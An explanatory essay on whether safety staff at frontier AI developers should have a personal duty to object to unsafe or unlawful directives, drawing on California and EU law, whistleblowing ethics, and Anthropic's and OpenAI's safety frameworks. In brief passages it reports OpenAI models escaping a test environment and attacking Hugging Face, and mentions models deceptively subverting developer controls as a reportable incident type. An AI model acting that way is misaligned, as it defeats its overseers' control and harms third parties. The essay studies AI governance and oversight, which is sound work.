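# Personal duties of safety staff at AI developers to object to unlawful or unsafe directives

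## What safety staff do and what a duty to object would mean

Safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess, reduce or report the dangers of those models. They test whether a model could escape its developer's control, or help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also judge whether the safeguards are adequate and advise the executives who decide on release. Those executives set the safety staff's deadlines and budgets and can usually dismiss them. A personal duty to object would require a named employee to resist a directive (an instruction from someone with authority over them) that they judge unlawful or unsafe, and would hold them accountable for staying silent.

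California and the European Union now regulate frontier AI developers, but the obligations fall on the company. Whether individuals should also bear some of them, and on what terms, depends on several distinctions that are easy to miss.

### The work and the directives that could cause a dispute

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, gives a fair picture of what testers need. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at these companies, lists the main items. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with most of the guardrails off. They should also have documentation, computing power, colleagues and enough time before release, with at least twenty business days recommended. A manager can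 withhold or cut any of these without tampering with test results.

The simplest directive staff might contest is to release a model before its tests finish. Others are to change a risk report, say from "we could not rule out" to "we found no evidence", or to leave an incident unreported. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. One reportable type is a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, but Kodama and Chen note that such behaviour does not count when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A manager could therefore prevent a report without explicitly ordering a cover-up, by telling the analyst to file the event as test behaviour or to keep investigating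 past the 15-day deadline.

In a hypothetical case, the head of evaluations at a frontier developer has a plan with five tests for biological risk. Her team has finished three: an exam in practical virology, probing by expert biologists, and an exercise in planning laboratory work. It has not run the other two, which are a trial comparing novices with and without the model and an attempt by outsiders to remove the safeguards. A week before launch, the chief executive tells her to certify in the published risk report that biological-risk testing is complete.

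### Ways of objecting

She could refuse to sign. Refusal withdraws her own contribution but may not stop anything, since the chief executive may find a deputy who will sign. She could escalate the matter to the board. She could also do either without the other, by signing under protest and writing to the board the same evening, or by refusing and telling nobody why. Or she could make an external report to a regulator, a prosecutor, a legislator or the public.

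Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, distinguishes reports within the organisation, to supervisory authorities and to the public through the media, and observes that public reports raise the most ethical questions. Much of the philosophical argument about whistleblowing concerns these, which break an employer's confidence and often end a career. Even if nobody can have a duty to make a public report, safety staff might still have a duty to withhold a signature or send the board a memo. A duty to object could be limited to such steps, which require less sacrifice and keep the company's secrets inside the company.

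It also matters whether the employee has a duty, a right, a protection or a veto. An employee with a duty to object breaches it by staying silent. The British accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for a public body's spending, has such a duty and must put an objection on record before carrying out a minister's instruction that fails certain standards. A right to object leaves the choice with the employee. Signatories of the EU Code commit to allowing open challenge of risk decisions, but their staff don't have to challenge them. A protection restrains the employer after an employee has spoken up. SB 53 forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm) against risk staff in California who report a catastrophic danger on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't require them to report. A veto lets the employee stop the act itself. The head of evaluations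 would have one if company rules barred any release without her signature.

An employee with a duty to object but no veto fulfills the duty by objecting, even if they are overruled and go back to work. A veto lets an employee block a model but doesn't, by itself, require them to object to any. People tend to confuse the two, which makes a duty sound more drastic than it is.

If safety staff are protected when they object but not required to object, the chief executive can still ask the head of evaluations why she chose to make trouble in launch week. If she had a duty to object, she could answer that she was required to. This seems the best practical argument for imposing a duty. But a duty without protection would be worse for her than having neither, because she could lose her job for objecting and face a penalty for failing to.

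### Unlawful directives and unsafe ones

The directive in the invented case is probably unlawful in California. Kodama and Chen say that false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could breach SB 53, and "testing is complete" is false. The head of evaluations can check that claim against the test log. A lawyer can advise her on whether the directive is lawful, and a court could ultimately decide.

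Now suppose the chief executive also reads the statute, cuts the plan from five tests to three, and asks her to certify again. The statement she would be certifying is now true. The directive is probably lawful, unless the company promised the two missing tests in its safety framework, which is its published account of how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. California law can hold the company to such a promise. Without one, she no longer has a rule to point to when she objects. But nobody has learned anything more about the model, so if she thought the release was unsafe before, she should still think so.

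There is no agreed standard to put in its place. The EU Code relies on the words "adequate" and "appropriate", and the twenty days are a recommendation, so a manager who allows eight has not clearly broken a rule. The Code and SB 53 also list different dangers. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which is absent from the SB 53 list that Kodama and Chen set out, while SB 53 covers AI systems that commit theft or extortion on their own. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation and that experts disagree on how probable the severe harms are.

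Her objection would also rest on a forecast about what strangers will do with the model months later. If she believes that skipping the two tests raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, that fivefold increase is a very good reason to wait. But by her own estimate, 1,999 in 2,000 such releases would not lead to a catastrophe, and after each of them she would seem to have delayed a product for nothing. The outcome of a single launch can't show whether she was right to object.

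The chief executive may have a competent biologist who says three tests are enough. If the law told safety staff to object to whatever they personally judged unsafe, nervous evaluators would object every month and confident ones never, and all of them could claim to have complied. An enforceable duty needs a trigger that an outsider can check, such as a planned test that did not run or a finding that disappeared between drafts. Such a trigger would miss some dangerous directives, but it would catch the unannounced cut from five tests to three if the duty required the evaluator to record the change and her view of it.

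### Obedience and at-will employment

By default, employment law in common-law countries requires employees to follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions about the work. California's Labor Code requires employees to comply substantially with the employer's directions, except where that would be impossible or unlawful or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. It lists no exception for directions that are dangerous to the public. On the face of it, then, the head of evaluations need not obey the first directive, to certify a falsehood, but must obey the revised one.

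Most American employees also work at will, which means either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none. This is the presumption in every state except Montana. Legislatures and courts have forbidden particular reasons for dismissal, so a lawsuit tends to depend on why the company acted. Because the company never had to give a reason, it can offer an ordinary one, such as a reorganisation. Most European countries instead require the employer to have a valid reason.

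*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, while the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Under at-will employment, the threat is credible even where carrying it out would be illegal, because the engineer would lose their salary immediately and might win a lawsuit only three years later.

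*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined what had weighed against speaking in thirty cases. Retaliation was a deterrent in 13 cases and not in 5, and its role was unclear in 12. Social consequences were a deterrent in 14. Concern about harm to the organisation was a deterrent in only 2, which is surprising given how much of the philosophical literature treats loyalty as the central problem. Because all thirty cases involved people who did blow the whistle, the sample excludes those who stayed silent for fear of retaliation, so 13 in 30 probably understates how often it deters people who have something to report.

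### Where a duty could come from

A legislature could impose a personal duty to object on safety staff, but the provisions that Kodama and Chen describe do not. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report incidents, and the Code requires "signatories" to do so. Individual employees receive reporting channels, notices and protection.

A company could put the duty in the employment contract or the job description. That would be quick, and it would make it awkward to dismiss someone for doing what their contract requires. But the duty would be hard to enforce, because ordinarily only the company can hold the employee to the contract, and in the case that matters, the chief executive who gave the directive would decide whether the company does so.

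*Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing 2023) describes a philosophical version of the same idea, Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's view that whistleblowing is an organisational practice. An organisation works only if people in interlocking roles all do their parts, so misconduct in one role threatens the whole, and reporting it is how the organisation corrects itself. On this view, internal investigators who expose corruption are doing their job. This fits safety staff well, since companies hire them to find problems. Jing objects that the account presupposes an organisation already committed to openness and accountability, and this objection is hard to answer. The account fits a head of evaluations whose chief executive wants to hear bad news, but in the example the chief executive, who should be correcting the problem, is the one giving her the order.

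Professional codes set a duty that the company cannot change. According to the overview *Engineering Ethics*, virtually all modern engineering codes make the health, safety and welfare of the public the engineer's primary obligation, ahead of clients and employers. This is the first canon in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body. The code requires engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority, so the duty can include reporting outside the company. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, asks its members to report signs of risk in the systems they work on. Under its code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, though careless reporting can itself do harm.

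These codes bind AI staff weakly. Evaluators have no equivalent of the licence that an engineer can lose for certifying an unsafe bridge, and they don't need ACM membership to test a model. Some philosophers doubt that membership of a profession should matter at all. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues that engineers in large organisations have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position.

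*Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) argues that whistleblowing is a dilemma only for someone who owes duties to both the public and a private employer. It holds that bioethicists, even when privately employed, have no obligation to defer to the judgment of private interests. This makes them more like civil servants and gives them a special duty to speak. The same argument may apply to safety staff. If a developer hires a head of evaluations to protect the public and tells the public so, it is odd for the developer then to expect her to put its interests above the public's. But she also knows trade secrets and quite possibly owns shares in the company. She seems to be a borderline case, and the analogy with bioethicists gets stronger the more the developer cites her work as a reason to trust its models.

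### De George's conditions and Davis's alternative

What remains is morality. Boot asks whether whistleblowing might lie beyond the call of duty, given that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison. The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher Richard De George, who wrote about engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his rule of thumb. An employee is permitted to go public about the safety of a product if:

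1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employee has told their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes an obligation only if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
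5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

A later version, which TU Delft uses in teaching, relaxes the third condition. It requires the employee to take only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the employee's own safety.

Suppose the head of evaluations has taken her objection to the board and lost. She can document that two tests did not run, but not that the model is dangerous, because the missing tests are the ones that might have shown it. On a strict reading, even her permission is in doubt, since the first condition requires that the product will do harm, and she knows only that it might. She is even further from meeting the fourth condition. This is a flaw in a rule for safety staff, because the more testing a company skips, the less evidence its employees have and the weaker their obligation becomes.

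Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, criticized the standard theory for not fitting what we know about whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists the mismatches as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm to others, which normally binds only when it requires a modest sacrifice, yet whistleblowers sacrifice a great deal. It requires serious harm, but many whistleblowers expose other kinds of wrongs or harm already done. It also requires likely success, but most whistleblowers prevent nothing. Davis's test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger and who testified to the presidential commission after it exploded, when his testimony could not save the crew. The thirty recent cases support Davis's point about success. Of the 17 whistleblowers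 whose expectations could be judged confidently, 12 had doubted that anyone would act. Under De George's fifth condition, many of those 12 probably had no obligation to speak.

Davis grounds the duty in complicity. As Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases him, a person must blow the whistle when:

1. they know of the problem through their involvement in the organisation responsible;
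2. they belong to it voluntarily;
3. they believe that what it is doing is morally wrong;
4. they believe that their involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless they report it;
5. they are justified in both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

The head of evaluations comes much closer to meeting these. The wrong is the false certificate, which she can prove, and she contributes to it by signing. She doesn't need evidence that speaking out will prevent an outbreak. Under this account, the duty also falls on the right people. Safety staff produce the document that makes a launch look responsible, so they have a duty that a salesman who overhears the conversation does not. However, the account seems to support refusing to sign more directly than reporting externally. If she refuses, much of her complicity ends, unless the company publishes her three results over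 someone else's signature.

Kline replies that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of the standard theory and of the model cases. His main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, when a report can damage a company's reputation and lose workers their jobs and shareholders their money. Preventing harm does explain it. SB 53 supports him here, since its protection depends on a danger to the public or a breach of the law, not on the employee's own part in the matter. But Davis was answering the question of who is obliged to report, which is separate from the question of whom to protect. Davis's sixth condition, that the employee's belief be true, is more awkward for a working rule. An employee can check whether a belief is justified but has no further way of checking that it is true, and experts disagree about the very beliefs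 at issue here. SB 53 is therefore the better model, because it requires only that the employee have reasonable cause for the belief.

Neither philosopher distinguishes between employees by how much they stand to lose. Kenyon argues that the duty to object should scale with the protection a person already has, because tenure, rank and credibility make it safer to complain and tend to go with advantages of race, sex and class. The head of evaluations has a title, a reputation and a way to reach the board. The junior evaluator who keeps the test log may have none of these, and would then owe less on Kenyon's view, despite knowing just as well that two lines of the log are blank.

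## Procedures for objecting at Anthropic and OpenAI

When safety staff object to a directive, the company's own rules determine who hears them first. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety frameworks that give staff a way to raise concerns. Neither framework requires staff to object or the company to hold a release while someone investigates an objection. The biggest difference is that Anthropic requires a designated employee to approve deployment decisions, whereas OpenAI's safety leaders advise and its chief executive decides.

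### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the latest known text, though Anthropic may have changed it since. *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking companies' terms, shows that the policy was dated August 14 when the database captured it in October. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over frontier model development.

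Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for carrying it out. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. The RSO also interprets the policy where its wording is ambiguous and receives reports of violations by the company. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. A founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large financial stake in the launches he might have to block.

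The RSO comes closer than anyone else at either company to having a personal duty to object. But the policy lists no circumstances in which the RSO must refuse approval, and it does not require the RSO to record doubts. An RSO who privately thought a release was unsafe and approved it anyway would not clearly have broken a rule.

The policy also leaves unclear who can overrule the RSO. The chief executive and the RSO together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. Read literally, it requires both to agree, which gives the RSO a veto. But it also has no rule on who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who may end it, so a chief executive who disagreed with the RSO could perhaps appoint a new one. The board could presumably overrule either of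 them, as in any company, but the policy sets no terms for that.

The two of them cannot approve a risk assessment alone if a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose the same risks, so Anthropic's would add little danger. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the assessment. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers make the Trust a useful body for a worried employee to reach, but the policy gives staff no direct way to contact it.

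### An objection at Anthropic, step by step

Suppose the head of evaluations, under orders to certify complete testing after three of five planned tests, works at Anthropic.

A safety employee at Anthropic could include her objection in the internal feedback on a Risk Report, the assessment of its models' dangers that the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and the company then asks for criticism of the report's methods and for gaps in its evidence. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). After approving the report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps the employee because the directors receive her criticism without her having to bypass anyone. A chief executive who withheld her feedback would violate Anthropic's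 Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's directors normally receive a staff member's feedback after the decision, and the policy doesn't require the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to answer it. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it publishes a separate analysis, which the feedback procedure doesn't cover. A staff member who objects in launch week may therefore have no file in which to record her objection. She may get an earlier chance, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before a model's internal deployment.

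She could instead report noncompliance with the policy, anonymously or under her own name. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, correct any noncompliance it confirms and protect the person who reported.

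The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. This gap is serious in her case because the chief executive gave the order, and the executive who receives her report probably answers to the chief executive. She could report to the RSO instead, but the RSO shares responsibility for the approval she disputes.

A safety employee's report of noncompliance at Anthropic would reach the board, but perhaps too late to affect a release. The directors get quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. They are told promptly only if the company has confirmed a report and found that it involves a material safety risk. If a launch is a week away and the investigation takes ten days, the model will be out before the investigation ends. Anthropic can pause a release at any time, but its policy doesn't require it to do so during an investigation.

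It is also unclear what counts as noncompliance. The false certificate probably qualifies, because the policy commits Anthropic to documenting its evaluations and their results. Cutting the plan from five tests to three and openly disclosing the change probably isn't noncompliance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, so she has no list of compulsory tests to cite.

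Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) makes fewer binding promises than its first version did. There may be good reasons for this flexibility, but it gives staff fewer breaches to report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider pausing. It also says its published safety goals are not "hard commitments".

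Anthropic partly makes up for this in a separate policy on noncompliance and retaliation, which it released internally in February and published in March. According to Anthropic (2026), the update adds reporting channels and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An evaluator unsure whether a missing test breaks a rule can therefore ask before accusing anyone. This seems especially valuable for junior staff, who have the most to lose from a mistaken formal complaint.

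### Who outside Anthropic would find out

Anthropic may tell the public about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to. An outsider is more likely to learn of a dispute indirectly. Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic says it narrowed access because some information is so sensitive that it must be restricted even inside the company. That reason is plausible, but narrower access also means fewer people can notice when a finding disappears between drafts.

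Outside reviewers could also find such a gap. Anthropic must commission a review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a defined degree and the redactions remove information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check might reveal that someone had mishandled the head of evaluations' report, but it does not cover whether she was right about the danger.

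The first of these reviews may now be compulsory, depending on how capable Anthropic's models have become. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article relaying the *Financial Times*, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article is weak evidence, but if it is right and the activated part is the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic can no longer publish a heavily redacted Risk Report without an outside review.

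The Trust also comments publicly, in the closing commentary it contributes to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The head of evaluations could also speak publicly herself. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise doesn't allow her to publish trade secrets.

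### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's main safety document is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and substantially revised in April 2025. It sets two thresholds for capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and explains how OpenAI's practices meet Californian and European rules.

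OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns its oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and may recommend approving a deployment, running further tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. The chief executive can therefore reject the group's advice without violating the framework.

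The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. This is arguably a stronger formal check than Anthropic's usual procedure, in which the board learns of an approval afterwards, but it depends on someone alerting the committee to a decision that may need to be reversed.

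It is less certain which decisions reach the Safety Advisory Group. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and that the board's committee oversees them. Read literally, this lets some determinations bypass the group, but the wording might be loose, since the post is a general explanation for the public. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

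### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff to test the models and assess the risks. OpenAI's Preparedness team did this work for catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web that relayed the report.

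An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial the next day and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether a distinct team still exists, but both say that senior staff lead the work by subject. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and said that the leaders of all three report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

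Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture, which may be too strong, since Jain presumably does. But a biologist and a cybersecurity specialist on the same team could compare notes, find that both had lost testing time before the same launch, and object together. On separate teams, each may see only a local scheduling problem. The new arrangement also makes the head of safety more important, because objections from all three areas pass through one person who reports to the company's leadership.

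### An objection at OpenAI, step by step

If the head of evaluations worked at OpenAI, she would probably take her complaint about the two missing tests to the leader for biological and chemical risks, and then to Jain. It could then go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group could recommend running the tests, but the chief executive could decline.

She could also use the Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI's general procedure for complaints about misconduct. The Preparedness Framework says that any employee can use it to report possible violations of the framework or problems with how OpenAI carries it out, and OpenAI promises to track and address these concerns. OpenAI published the policy in 2024, after a scandal over exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. The policy provides an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. California now requires large frontier developers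 to have an anonymous channel.

OpenAI keeps a record of reports to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive material. This lets an evaluator check whether her findings reached the group intact. But the record need not mention an individual evaluator's dissent, and the framework does not appear to require a chief executive who rejects the group's advice to write down why. If the board's committee later reviewed such a decision, it might find the group's recommendation but no explanation of why it was rejected.

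An objection at OpenAI can stop work only indirectly, by persuading the decision-makers that a model has reached a threshold for which the safeguards aren't ready. As at Anthropic, the public might never learn that anyone had objected.

Both companies' frameworks allow staff to object but do not require it. Anthropic has a reporting process for staff, and OpenAI's framework says employees "can" raise concerns. If the head of evaluations signed the false certificate and kept quiet, she might breach other company rules on honesty, but she would not breach any duty to object under either framework.

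### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI (2025), is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it includes a score, the passages supporting it, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

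Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between typical commitments and the best existing ones was largest in governance, where the median was 20% against a possible 75%. Companies could therefore improve their governance rules without waiting for advances in the science of evaluation.

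The governance score has six parts: risk culture, decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. Willingness to speak up would fall under risk culture, so the 20% median isn't a score for speak-up culture. A high score on that point wouldn't prove much either, because the study measures whether a company has documented a commitment, not whether anyone keeps it, and a company could get credit for a hotline that its staff are afraid to call.

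The results on independent oversight are more informative here. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning an adjacent role without detail. OpenAI received no credit for such a role. The study also found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The study appeared before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% score applies to an older version, but the rewrite kept the RSO.

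### The case for internal audit

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who are employees who check whether a company follows its own procedures. Internal auditors normally report to the board or its audit committee, so the managers they check do not control what the directors hear. Stelling and colleagues argue that such independent oversight helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries, and that its absence may matter more as AI capabilities and competition increase.

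An auditor who compared the test plan with the log would find two blank lines for the missing tests, without needing to know any virology. The auditor would report this to the board as a routine matter, so the junior evaluator who keeps the log would not have to accuse anyone, and the head of evaluations would not have to risk her job by refusing to sign. Auditors could also examine how the company had handled earlier complaints and receive complaints about the chief executive, for which Anthropic's policy has no special rule.

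Internal auditors also depend on the company for their salaries, even if a board committee protects them. They can tell much more easily that a test did not run than that it ran badly. An audit six months after the launch would be too late for the dangerous model, although expecting one might discourage the false certificate. Auditors would therefore complement objections by safety staff. They could catch breaches of procedure, but someone who understands the tests would have to judge that a properly tested model is still too dangerous.

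Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy and a yearly outside check of its procedures. But the policy doesn't specify who conducts the internal reviews or guarantee that they are independent of management. Anthropic has also invited embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, says they have begun work.

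### Who stopped the work in 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in the summer of 2026, which offers a chance to see whether staff objections had any effect. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused some work in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On August 7 it paused activities that involved Astra, a model then in development, and did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

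The published accounts present all of these as decisions by the company. None mentions an employee who objected, refused or went to the board. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not resume their work until they had brought the training runs up to the new requirements. She was describing a restriction that leadership had imposed on researchers. Safety staff may well have been pressing for it, but her words don't show that.

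The absence of reported objections is weak evidence that nobody objected. A company explaining a pause to customers and regulators has little reason to add that an evaluator had to threaten to resign first. A dated memo or board minute could settle the question, but neither company's framework requires it to publish such records. The attack on Hugging Face also came to light outside OpenAI, so the company had strong reasons to act even if every employee had been willing to continue.

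Anthropic gave its most explicit account of a delay in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and move dozens of employees from building models to work such as security and monitoring. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the decision precautionary and said no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. If that is accurate, management was not responding to an objection it accepted as well founded, though it may have accommodated one it considered exaggerated.

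The Astra pause shows most clearly what safety staff contributed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded after an internal evaluation that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet classified the model and stressed that the assessment was preliminary, but it paused the work that did not meet its new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

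The evaluators' finding led OpenAI to pause, apparently without anyone having to object. That is how a safety framework should work, and it suggests that a personal duty to object would matter less where leaders are willing to act on bad news. But the pause depended on the words "cannot rule out", which a manager might ask an evaluator to soften. If someone at OpenAI had changed them to "found no evidence", the company would have had much less reason to pause, and its framework would not have required the evaluator to tell anyone about the change.

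## American law on reporting and refusing

Like SB 53, the federal whistleblower bills would protect safety staff who object without requiring them to object. Protection for reporting is now fairly broad, but refusing is riskier. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employee who refuses an order can rely on the state's main whistleblower statute only if the order was actually unlawful.

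### Refusing an illegal order in California

The oil company Atlantic Richfield dismissed Gordon Tameny in 1975 after fifteen years of employment. He alleged that he was fired for refusing his superiors' instructions to pressure independent service stations into cutting their petrol prices as part of an illegal price-fixing scheme. The company replied that it could dismiss an at-will employee for any reason. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that an employer has no authority to demand that an employee commit a crime, and that an employee fired for refusing can sue for wrongful discharge as a tort, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. A tort claim can bring damages for distress and punitive damages as well as lost pay.

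Judges later confined *Tameny* claims to public policies found in a constitution, a statute or a regulation made under one. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a quality inspector at an aircraft parts maker said he had lost his job for objecting when the company shipped parts that had failed inspection. The court let his claim proceed because federal aviation regulations supplied the policy. An AI evaluator in his position would need an equivalent rule, and until recently hardly any existed. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, adds in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply this kind of protection in a given case.

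Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers employees in every industry. Under subdivision (b), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of state or federal law. She can disclose it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employer also may not retaliate because it thinks she *may* report. Subdivision (c) forbids retaliation for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation.

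An honest mistake has different consequences under the two subdivisions. Suppose the head of evaluations reports the order to certify her unfinished tests as complete. If a court later decides that the certificate would have been lawful, she keeps her protection as long as her belief was reasonable. If she only refused to sign, she may lose it. Subdivision (c) has no "reasonable cause" wording, and in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) a state appeal court required the employee to show that the activity would actually have broken the law. This legal requirement matches Davis's sixth condition, that the belief be true, and is just as awkward.

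She can reduce the risk by refusing in writing and giving her reason. A note telling the chief executive that the certificate would breach SB 53 is a disclosure to someone with authority over her, so subdivision (b) covers it even though he already knows what he ordered. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub fired a bartender who had complained to its owner about unpaid wages, and the California Supreme Court held that a report counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows of the violation.

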